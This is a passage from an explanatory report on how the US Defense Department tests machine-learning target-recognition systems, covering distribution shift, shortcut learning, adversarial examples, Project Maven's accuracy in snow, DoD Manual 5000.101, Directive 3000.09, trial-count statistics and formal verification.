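Here "sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach. If two models agree on nearly all desert images and disagree on most snowy ones, a desert test can't show which to choose. Some papers, such as *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), define the divergence without the factor of two and drop the half from the bound.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single model of this kind could achieve. It is small if one such model could perform well in both desert and snow.

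To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often there than in the source domain, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½ d gives the bound.

The bound is correct, but it is rarely tight enough to use. Suppose one pair of possible truck detectors disagrees on 2 percent of snow-free images and 90 percent of snowy ones, and no pair has a larger gap. Half the divergence is then 88 percent. If λ is 4 percent, the bound is

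5% + 88% + 4% = 97%

This guarantees that the detector will be right at least 3 percent of the time. In the example it is right 30 percent of the time, so the guarantee is true but too loose to be useful.

Large values like this are common with flexible models. Developers can approximate the divergence from unlabeled images by training a second model, called a domain discriminator, to distinguish source images from target images, as *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) explains. A modern network would easily distinguish snow from sand. Half the divergence would then be close to its maximum of 100 percent, and the bound would rule out almost no error rate. A high bound does not prove that the detector will fail, because the bound also covers models much worse than the one the developers trained.

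*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) notes that the tightness of the bound depends on which models the divergence covers, and tightens it by including only models that already meet certain conditions. But with fewer models to choose from, the best one may do worse on the two domains together, which raises λ.

Measuring λ requires labels from the target domain, and with enough of them a tester could measure the detector's accuracy there directly. Even estimating the divergence requires target images. A program office preparing for a war in an unfamiliar place may have neither labels nor images. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation*, the divergence can also be hard to estimate because it requires finding the worst case over all pairs, and the original bound covers only yes-or-no classification. *Transferability in Deep Learning*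 describes later work that extends the theory to other ways of measuring error and gives tighter bounds.

The theory has been more useful for designing training methods. One approach trains a model to represent images so that a domain discriminator cannot distinguish source from target. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) treats the bound as the main motivation for this method. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that making the domains look alike is not enough if no model does well on both. Careless alignment could match snowy images of trucks with desert images of empty ground. The detector would then still be wrong, even though the discriminator could not separate the domains.

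### Shortcuts and equally good models

The bound limits how much error can grow but doesn't explain why a model that works in the desert would fail in snow. Often the model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. It has then learned what *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) calls a shortcut, a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions.

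Trucks in desert footage might nearly always have a dark shadow beside them. If the shadow and the truck's outline both identify every truck, nothing in training favors the outline, so the software may learn to rely on the shadow. Under an overcast winter sky there may be no shadow, and the software could miss a truck that a person would still recognize. Assuming that it would see the truck as a person does is a form of anthropomorphizing, which the Defense Innovation Board warned against, including in how people expect a system to behave.

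Zech and colleagues (2018) found something similar when they trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The network ranked a pneumonia case above a healthy one 93 percent of the time on new images from those two systems, but only 82 percent of the time on images from a third. It could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one system than in the other, so the hospital system was a good predictor of the diagnosis. Using this shortcut would have raised the network's score on an independent test set from the same two systems.

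Several different rules can fit the same training data equally well, and the developers may not know which one the system learned. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data with the same method, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test, but their results varied far more on some altered images, such as pixelated ones.

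Two versions of the truck detector that both score 95 percent on the ordinary test could score 30 percent and 70 percent in snow, and the ordinary test gives no reason to prefer either one. Choosing a version that scores 95.1 percent over one that scores 95.0 would be close to choosing at random. If developers retrain the detector and its score stays at 95 percent, the new version may still have learned a different rule, so the old version's success in snow isn't strong evidence that the new one will succeed there.

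### From ImageNet to large pretrained models

For years, researchers measured progress in computer vision mainly with ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The task was the same, and the researchers had not deliberately altered the images or their country of origin, so small differences in how people selected photographs were enough to cause a substantial drop.

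Larger changes caused larger drops. For a test set called ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues (2019) asked people to photograph household objects at home from unusual angles and against assigned backgrounds. Models scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. This test is closer to the truck detector's problem because it showed familiar objects from unfamiliar viewpoints.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled WILDS, a set of tests based on shifts in data that occur in practice. In one, a model identifies tumors in microscope images of tissue. Its accuracy was 93 percent on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70 percent on images from a new hospital. In another, a model classifies buildings and land use in satellite images. On images taken later than its training data, it was right about 53 percent of the time overall but only about 32 percent of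 the time in Africa, its worst region, a gap that the overall score alone would not show.

Later models trained on much larger collections of images produced different results. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the internet. Radford and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, an older type of network trained on ImageNet. The two had the same accuracy on ImageNet, although CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet's labeled examples.

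| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New ImageNet test set (2019) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP almost eliminated the drop on ObjectNet. But when OpenAI's researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet using labeled examples, its ImageNet accuracy rose by about 9 points while its average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. A military office that adapts a large model to its own desert footage could therefore raise its test score without improving the model's performance in snow. Without adaptation, CLIP was also weak at several specialized tasks, including classifying satellite images.

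Researchers still disagree about how much of the improvement reflects an ability to handle new conditions. CLIP's training set of hundreds of millions of images contains sketches, odd angles and snowy scenes, so a test that was out of distribution for an ImageNet model may be in distribution for CLIP. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated a large web dataset into natural photographs and artistic renditions such as drawings, then trained CLIP models on the separated data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025). Much of the original performance on renditions depended on having renditions in the training data.

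*LAION-C* (2025), by Li and colleagues, reports more mixed results. It tests models on six kinds of image distortion designed to be unfamiliar even to those trained on web data. The distortions were difficult for current models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-4o, but the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. In earlier work, people had usually done better. The most capable vision models therefore seem to have become somewhat more robust to unfamiliar images, in addition to being trained on a wider range of them.

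For ordinary photographs, the gap is much smaller than it was in 2019. The improvement is less certain for infrared video of foreign military vehicles, since the internet has few such images. A program office can't assume a large model has closed the gap for its own sensors and targets until it tests the model on them.

### Predicting performance from ordinary tests

Some researchers argue that failures under shift are more predictable than this suggests. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models on ordinary and shifted test data, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. After a standard rescaling of the accuracies, the results often fell close to a straight line, so models with better ordinary scores also did better under the shift. Where this holds, improving the ordinary score is a sensible way to improve performance in new conditions, and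 a tester can use a new model's ordinary score to predict its accuracy under the shift.

Drawing the line normally requires labeled data from the new conditions. Baek and colleagues (2022) found that when models' accuracies fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree often do too. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a team with several truck detectors could use unlabeled winter footage to estimate their accuracy in snow, though it would still need that footage.

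Even when the model that performs best in one environment also performs best in another, it may still perform too poorly there to be used. Suppose one detector scores 90 percent in the desert and 20 percent in snow, while another scores 95 and 30. The second is better in both settings, but neither is fit for winter use.

Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship between ordinary scores and scores under shift for some artificial image distortions and for tissue images from new hospitals. Teney and colleagues (2023) found real datasets on which models with better ordinary scores did worse under shift, which can happen when a model raises its ordinary score by relying more on a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks show a straight-line relationship because their shifts don't break the shortcuts that models use. If that is right, the relationship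 is least dependable when shortcuts matter most. Ordinary scores are a reasonable guide to performance under mild shifts that resemble ones already studied, but a poor basis for deciding whether a detector trained in the desert is ready for winter.

### Military cases

The most widely reported military example is Project Maven, which the Defense Department started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images and other data. In April 2024 the Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent (York, 2024, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*). Maven's rate fell to 30 percent in snow.

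The snow figure is the same as the one in the truck example, but the public knows very little about how it was measured. The article doesn't give the number of images, the mix of sensors, the rate of false alarms or any figure for soldiers in snow. Snow can hide a tank from people too, so some of the drop may come from harder images rather than a weakness in the software.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, told The Wire China about similar failures elsewhere. She said that algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green. In Ukraine, the software had trouble recognizing tanks at all, and it could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, so it was useless for judging whether a strike had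 succeeded. Both the background and the categories the software had to separate had changed there.

Manson told The Wire China that the team collected new satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain their algorithms. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10 and 30 percent, then started to recover. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she recalled that staff pressed companies including Microsoft to improve the algorithms overnight. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), by May 2022, three months into the invasion, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on its busiest day.

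That output shows that an imperfect detector can be valuable when people check its results, but it doesn't measure the detector's accuracy. Retraining worked because the invasion produced long columns of tanks to photograph, and the United States was supporting Ukraine from outside the fighting. The delay also matters because the United States might need the software to work on the first day of a war of its own.

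The Defense Department has tried to prepare for one such war. Manson says it began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and that an algorithm trained on them could recognize a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Yet accuracy remained lower than anyone wanted. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), she explains that ocean spray on the lens of a drone boat could interrupt the tracking of a ship. Training on images of the right ships doesn't help much if a wet lens makes the ships look different from those images.

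Outsiders can't check most of this. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Much of the detail comes from Manson's interviews, so her book and podcast appearances don't independently confirm each other. Manson says the project team itself struggled to test accuracy, partly because it had no human baseline. The 84 percent figure for soldiers suggests that somebody later made a comparison, though its design isn't public. The reports are good evidence that accuracy fell sharply in unfamiliar conditions, but only weak evidence of exactly how much.

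A system can also overestimate its accuracy on unfamiliar data, as in an Air Force case from 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports remarks by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time.

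Most image classifiers produce a confidence figure by converting a score for each class into a percentage. If zᵢ is the score for class i, the usual formula, called softmax, is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Scores of 4 for "missile," 1 for "truck" and 1 for "building" give "missile" a confidence of about 91 percent. The formula only compares the scores with one another and doesn't measure how unusual the image is, so an image unlike anything in the training data can also get 91 percent. Confidence figures can be accurate on familiar data and badly wrong on unfamiliar data. When they are accurate, roughly nine in ten answers with 90 percent confidence are correct. An analyst who had learned to accept high-confidence detections would have little reason to doubt them after the sensor changed. Detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation requires a separate check.

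Simpson blamed the training data. That is plausible, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his description doesn't isolate a cause. Defense One gives no sample size, and no data from the test appear to be public. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included the story in its December 13 news digest but credited it to Defense One, so there is only one account of what he said.

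Defense One also explains that the Air Force can't easily collect more data, as driverless-car companies do, because Chinese and Russian missiles are much harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians and streetlights. Developers increasingly use synthetic images to fill the gaps.

### Adversarial inputs

An enemy can cause a distribution shift simply by putting more trucks under netting. A more precise method is to use an adversarial input, which has been altered to make a model give the wrong answer, often without fooling a person. Unlike the weather, an adversary can search for a model's weaknesses.

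Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of why tiny changes can have large effects. Imagine a model that multiplies each of an image's n numbers by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker changes every number by a small amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that all the changes push the total the same way. If each weight has size m, the total changes by

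εmn

For a high-definition color frame, n is about 6.2 million. If ε is one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, about 0.004, and m is 0.001, the total changes by about 24. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the total by about εm√n, or 0.01. A detector could therefore pass every test with random camera noise and still fail when an attacker makes equally small changes. Real networks are more complicated than this example, but the paper argues they behave similarly enough for the same attack to work.

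Such precise changes require access to the image file, which an enemy being watched by a drone won't usually have. Attacks on physical objects are cruder but possible. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving vehicle. The classifier they were attacking misread the sign in 84.8 percent of the frames. They knew the details of that classifier, which an enemy might not. Keeping those details secret gives only partial protection, because in other experiments, changes designed to fool one model often fooled another trained for the same task.

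Developers can reduce the problem by training a model on adversarial images. Madry and colleagues (2018) did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Against a strong attack that changed each pixel slightly, accuracy rose from about 4 percent to 46 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 95 to 87 percent. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74 percent against a similar attack on the same dataset. These figures apply only to small changes of the kind tested, so a model trained this way may have no special protection against a painted pattern on a truck's roof.

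## Testing a system before it is fielded

A program office has to test its truck detection software before a unit depends on it, because it can't otherwise know whether the software relies on shadows or fails in snow. Developmental testers try the software first, and then operational testers try it with ordinary crews and analysts.

The two groups work from different kinds of documents. Webinar slides on AI testing from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, distinguish instructions and manuals, which set out what testers must do, from guidebooks, which explain how. Developmental testers have the two 2025 guidebooks. The one on autonomous systems, from the Department of Defense (2025), is mainly for independent government test teams and recommends iterative evaluation, in which testers re-examine a system as its capabilities grow. The Department of Defense's *Developmental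 Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page of the developmental test office, describes the necessary tools as "still emerging" and comprehensive testing as a challenge for many AI components.

In December 2024, the Department of Defense's operational test office issued binding rules for operational testers in *DoD Manual 5000.101*. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the method behind the truck detector, and excludes generative AI.

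### Four sets of data

The manual divides a program's data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Where the data come from | Do developers have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model its task | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes |
| Validation | Check learning and tune the training settings | The same population as the training data | Yes |
| Test | Find the finished model's capabilities and limits | Possibly the same population again | Yes |
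| Independent test | Judge operational performance | Existing scenarios, such as those for defense planning | No |

"Validation" here is a step in building a model, largely unrelated to the validation that checks whether a system meets its sponsor's need.

Testers keep the final test set to themselves because developers can pass a test by trying often enough. Suppose a detector passes if it finds all of 29 trucks. A version that misses 10 percent of trucks on average has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developers submit ten equally poor versions and the testers use fresh trucks each time, the chance that at least one passes is about 38 percent. Using the same 29 trucks every time would raise that chance, since the developers could adjust the model until it found those particular trucks. The manual lets developers repeat training until the model reaches its required scores, so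 testers need a final set that had no part in that process.

The manual's wording leaves two gaps. Under one paragraph, developers and testers share the test dataset, but under a later one, testers must "withhold and reserve the test datasets". The later paragraph presumably refers to the independent set, but a contract should say so. The independent set must also have "no common instance" with the others. Two consecutive frames from the same drone video are different instances, so an office could put one in the training data and the other in the independent set without breaking the rule. The detector would then be tested on a truck it had practically already seen, which would inflate its score. Assigning whole flights or whole locations to one set or the other would prevent this.

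To check for overlap, testers need the developers' data. The manual makes the program manager responsible for giving them access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. A company that builds and tests its own models would already have this access. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many testing methods from AI research are inadequate for defense programs because one organization develops the system and another tests it.

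### Out-of-distribution samples and the word "within"

The independent test set must contain some samples like the training data and some out-of-distribution samples, which the training distribution would not normally produce. According to the manual, the purpose is to demonstrate robustness to "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". This seems to conflict with the "reliable" principle, under which the Department tests a capability within its defined uses.

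Most of the conflict comes from confusing the training distribution with the domain of use. A truck in a snowy forest is outside the detector's training distribution but inside its domain of use, so the principle requires testing the detector on such scenes. Conversely, if the crews filmed in the rain, rainy scenes are in the training distribution even though the specification prohibits using the detector in rain.

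Fog is outside both, so the principle, read literally, doesn't require testing in it. But drones will fly into fog, and a commander would want to know whether the detector then draws false boxes or none. The manual partly covers this by requiring that the independent set allow for erroneous inputs and that testers assess how well users can predict what a system will do when it "exits the expected performance envelope". Guidance for conventional weapons goes further. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* has planners stress a system to at least the limits of its mission profile and, for some systems, "beyond the normal operating limits".

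The White House's June memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Given this distinction, "within" is best read as a limit on what the Department vouches for, though testers can still look beyond it. A trial in fog wouldn't justify using the detector in fog, but it would help the office write an accurate warning.

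One clause of the manual is hard to reconcile with this reading. It requires test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, but with test cases chosen "within the specific performance envelope(s)". Read literally, the clause would have testers study how a system leaves its envelope without testing it outside. It may refer to cases near the edge, such as snowfall slightly lighter than the prohibited kind, but the manual doesn't explain.

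The manual doesn't specify how many of the test samples should be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the system was trained on. That share can decide whether the same software passes. The manual also calls for the test set to be operationally representative, which would keep the share small if unfamiliar conditions are rare in the field. Reporting separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar samples avoids the problem.

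### Testing the model alone

The manual lists activities that tests of the model by itself "may include" and activities that tests of the model inside a system "must include". Operational testers therefore have discretion over the first stage and could rely on results from the developers or from developmental testing.

The basic measures are accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose 100 trucks appear in the test footage and the detector draws 120 boxes, 90 of them around trucks. Its recall, the share of trucks it found, is 90 percent, and its precision, the share of boxes that were correct, is 75 percent. Quoting only one of these can hide a serious weakness, because a detector that boxed every object in view would have perfect recall however many of its boxes were wrong.

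Testers must also allow for differences between models trained on the same data, for instance by comparing how well several retrained copies of the truck detector perform in snow.

The manual also names some techniques from software engineering. In differential testing, testers run similar programs on the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. This needs no labels, so they could run two detectors over thousands of hours of unlabeled video and study only the scenes where one detects a truck and the other doesn't. The method won't expose a mistake that both detectors make. Fuzz testing feeds a program random or malformed input, such as a corrupted video frame, to see whether it crashes or returns nonsense.

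### Testing the model with the system and its users

A model that passes its tests on a developer's servers can behave differently on a drone. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer digits, and the compressed model may miss a few trucks that the original barely detected. The manual requires testers to consider the effects of compression and conversion, examine how the model interacts with other models and components, run operational test cases, and evaluate the consequences of the model's errors.

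Test results also depend on the people using the system. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on Air Force systems, describes operational testing as done under conditions as close as possible to combat, which for the truck detector would include tired analysts. Suppose the detector marks 92 of 100 trucks. A rested analyst wrongly rejects five of those detections but spots two of the eight trucks the software missed, so the report lists 89. Ten hours into a shift, the same analyst rejects 12 correct detections and finds none of the missed trucks, so the report lists 80. The software performed identically both times, but if the mission needs 90 trucks in the report, both reports fall short.

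The manual has testers measure response time, workload and how often the system does things nobody intended. They also assess whether users can interpret its outputs and notice unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm. A useful trial for the detector would include deliberate failures, such as a stretch of video in which it misses every truck, to see how long the analysts take to notice.

The manual also covers live fire testing, which traditionally examines how well equipment survives attack. For AI, the attacks must include data poisoning (tampering with the data developers use) and evasion (deceiving the finished model). Testers must also try to extract information from the system, as an enemy with access to it might.

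### Weapons that select their own targets

If the Department puts the truck detector into a munition that circles over an area and attacks any military truck it finds, the munition is an autonomous weapon under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It qualifies because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not cover the analysts' version, which carries no weapon.

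The directive repeats the "reliable" principle almost word for word, which makes it part of the Department's standing policy, at least for weapons. It also adds test requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Department buys them. These weapons must undergo realistic developmental and operational testing that covers adversaries who adapt, and testers must analyze unexpected behavior that emerges when the system's parts interact. For weapons with AI, the tests must confirm that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This requirement is sensible, since retraining was how Project Maven recovered in Ukraine, but it also means that the tested version may soon be replaced.

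Most new autonomous weapons need two approvals from senior officials. Before formal development, the officials check that test plans are in place and that the planned standard is sufficient given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Before fielding, they check that testing has assessed performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a base against incoming missiles. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the directive's testing section.

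The directive requires designers to minimize the probability of failures and defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. It sets no maximum failure rate, but the under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

These rules may have changed recently. The White House's June 2026 memorandum gave the Department 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to June 5, which put the deadline at September 3. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending on July 24. In mid-August the official list of directives, the Department of War's *DoW Directives*,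 still showed the January 2023 version unchanged, but the directive may have been revised since. The testing manual still had its original text in April 2025. It could also change, because the memorandum requires the Department to bring all relevant policies into line and separately orders standardized test methods for national security AI within 120 days.

### How many trials

Neither the manual nor the directive specifies how many trials are enough. The manual has testers set the scope of testing by risk, based on an assessment of what could go wrong in the mission and how badly. This fills a gap in the "reliable" principle, which treats all AI capabilities alike. But the manual doesn't say how much testing each level of risk requires. Testers could determine this by deciding which failure rate would be unacceptable and then testing until the results rule it out.

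If a system fails in a share p of trials, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95 percent confidence when this chance is no more than 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is roughly 3/n. Engineers call this the rule of three. The last column below repeats the test in each of the truck detector's 648 combinations of conditions:

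| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | In all 648 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 18,792 |
| 1% | 299 | 193,752 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,940,760 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 1.9 billion |

If each flight films 50 different trucks, showing a miss rate below 1 percent takes six flights per combination, or 3,888 flights in total. At one flight a day, that would take more than ten years.

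A test that allows no failures rejects many good systems. A detector that misses only 5 percent of trucks has about a 23 percent chance of getting through a 29-truck test without a miss. Testing 103 trucks and allowing up to five misses raises that detector's chance of passing to about 59 percent, and the longer test is no more likely to pass a bad detector. For the 1 percent limit, allowing a single miss raises the number of trucks required from 299 to 473.

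Trucks on the same flight also share the same light, haze and background, so they aren't fully independent. If m trucks share a flight and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 trucks per flight and a correlation of 0.2 within each flight, 600 trucks filmed on 12 flights provide about as much information as 56 independent trucks. If the system missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Adding twelve flights would help much more than filming more trucks on the existing flights.

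The 95 percent confidence also applies to each combination separately. Being 95 percent confident in all 648 claims together would require about 943 trials without a failure per combination, or 611,064 in total.

### Reducing the number of trials

Nobody tests this way, and a program has several ways to manage with less. Each replaces trials with an assumption.

Pairwise designs reduce flying the most. With 299 trucks in each of the 12 flight conditions that cover every pair of values, the total falls from 193,752 trucks to 3,588. Testers must then assume that no serious failure requires a combination of three or more values.

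A pooled statistical model uses test results from some conditions to estimate miss rates in others. In a logistic regression, testers could write the odds of a miss as a baseline multiplied by one factor for terrain, another for season, and so on. For the truck detector, they would need to estimate 13 numbers instead of 648 separate miss rates. Suppose the miss rate in easy conditions is 2 percent, winter multiplies the odds by three, and netting multiplies them by five. The model then predicts a miss rate of about 23 percent for netting in winter, even if nobody has flown a test of that combination.

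The prediction holds only if the effects combine in this simple way. White netting on snow might hide a truck almost completely, and then 23 percent would be far too low. Testers can add terms for every pair of values, but they then have to estimate 72 numbers. Even the simplest version has 13 numbers, which take at least 13 distinct conditions to estimate, and there are only 12 flight conditions. A test design can therefore trigger most faults without including enough conditions to measure how often they occur.

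Simulation allows as many trials as the computers can run. The manual promotes combinations of live, virtual and constructive testing. In live testing, real people operate real equipment; in virtual testing, real people operate simulated equipment; and in constructive testing, both are simulated. The manual calls for simulation particularly to test rare and dangerous conditions and to explore how a system fails without endangering anyone.

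Testing a model in simulation assumes that it makes the same mistakes on rendered scenes as on real ones. The manual requires testers to verify, validate and accredit a simulation before they rely on it, which means comparing it with live trials. Suppose the detector misses 4 percent of a million simulated trucks and 9 percent of 200 real trucks in matching conditions. The simulation understates the miss rate by about five percentage points. The plausible range for the real miss rate is still roughly 5 to 13 percent, because the million simulated trials don't reduce the uncertainty from testing only 200 real trucks. Simulation is more dependable for finding failures, since a crew can check whether a suspicious case is real.

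Finally, testers can concentrate on the conditions that matter most. If planners expect nearly all encounters to occur in 100 of the 648 combinations, 299 trucks in each of those and one in each of the others add up to 30,448. This is close to what the manual means by risk-based scope. The approach depends on predicting where the unit will fight and how much harm a mistake there would do. An enemy who learns which combinations were tested with only one truck will choose those.

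Programs can combine these methods, and most would probably have to. The result then depends on the assumptions of every method used, and a commander reading "under 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence" cannot see those assumptions unless the test report lists them next to the number.

### Very low failure rates

Even combined, these methods provide little assurance that a system will almost never fail. For the most critical functions, aircraft regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing would have to run for about 3 billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 342 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, long before modern machine learning.

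Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

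If the Department decided that the truck-hunting munition could strike a civilian vehicle no more than once in 100,000 engagements, it would need about 300,000 test engagements against realistic targets with no civilian vehicle struck. Strictly, the count starts again after any significant software change, because the earlier trials tested a different system. A weapon that its owners must be able to reprogram quickly will therefore never build up that record. Confidence in so low a rate has to come largely from the design, for instance from a restricted target area or a person who confirms each strike.

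### Formal verification

Unlike sampling, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set. For a neural network, the claim to be proved is usually that the output has a certain property for every input in a set X. If the proof succeeds, X contains no exceptions, so an adversary can't find one by searching it.

A simple method tracks the range of values each part of the network can take. Suppose one unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so it is positive for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. A program can repeat this step through every layer. The ranges tend to widen because the method does not track how values are related. If two units both output a, their difference is always zero, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove the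 property, even when it holds.

Exact methods avoid this by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For each unit that could do either, the program examines both possibilities, so 300 such units can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. In practice, the program can rule out most of them early.

Katz and colleagues (2017) used an exact method to check 45 small neural networks built for an experimental system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. They proved that some desired properties held over whole ranges of inputs and found counterexamples to others. This is a favorable case for the "reliable" principle because engineers can define the domain of use as five ranges of numbers and check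 all of it.

The truck detector's input is a video frame of 6.2 million numbers, and nobody has a formula for the set of all frames that show a truck in a snowy forest. Developers can instead take one image and try to prove that no tiny change to its pixels alters the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) did this for large image classifiers, with a statistical guarantee in place of a strict proof. Their ImageNet model was certifiably right on 49 percent of images for changes up to a fixed size. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size is about a third of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale, which is far smaller than the change snow makes.

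A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. It can show that the detector gives the same answer for two nearly identical images, but not that the answer is correct, that the camera is in focus or that the analyst is paying attention. Even the proven property may fail in practice, because many proofs treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computer chips round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2021) used rounding errors to construct images that fooled networks the verification tools had certified.

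Formal methods may be more useful for the ordinary software around a model. Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or ask the operator. Engineers can state that rule in terms of a clock and a set of coordinates and prove that the control software follows it, whatever the truck detector reports. They would still have to assume that the coordinates are right, and an enemy who can interfere with GPS may be able to make them wrong.

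### Public test results

The Department doesn't appear to have published both the design and the results of any operational test of a machine-learning system under the manual. The accuracy figures for Project Maven and the Air Force general's account of the targeting program did not include sample sizes.

In August 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. A program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated close combat. The program received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to get from its sensors. Even if the five rounds count as independent trials, they rule out only a loss rate above about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. All five were against the same pilot, so they are also weak evidence of how the program would do against others.

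DARPA then moved to real aircraft. In April 2024 it reported that AI programs had flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board but, according to DARPA, did not have to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The agency did not release a record of wins and losses. Because the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the same period, the 21 flights did not all test the same system, but they showed that a team could revise and fly such software quickly.

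## How the "traceable" principle's documentation supports testing

The X-62A team changed its flight software so often that a result from one flight is hard to use without a record of the software version on board. The "traceable" principle calls for records of this kind. It says that relevant personnel should understand the Department's AI, and that methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation must be open to audit.

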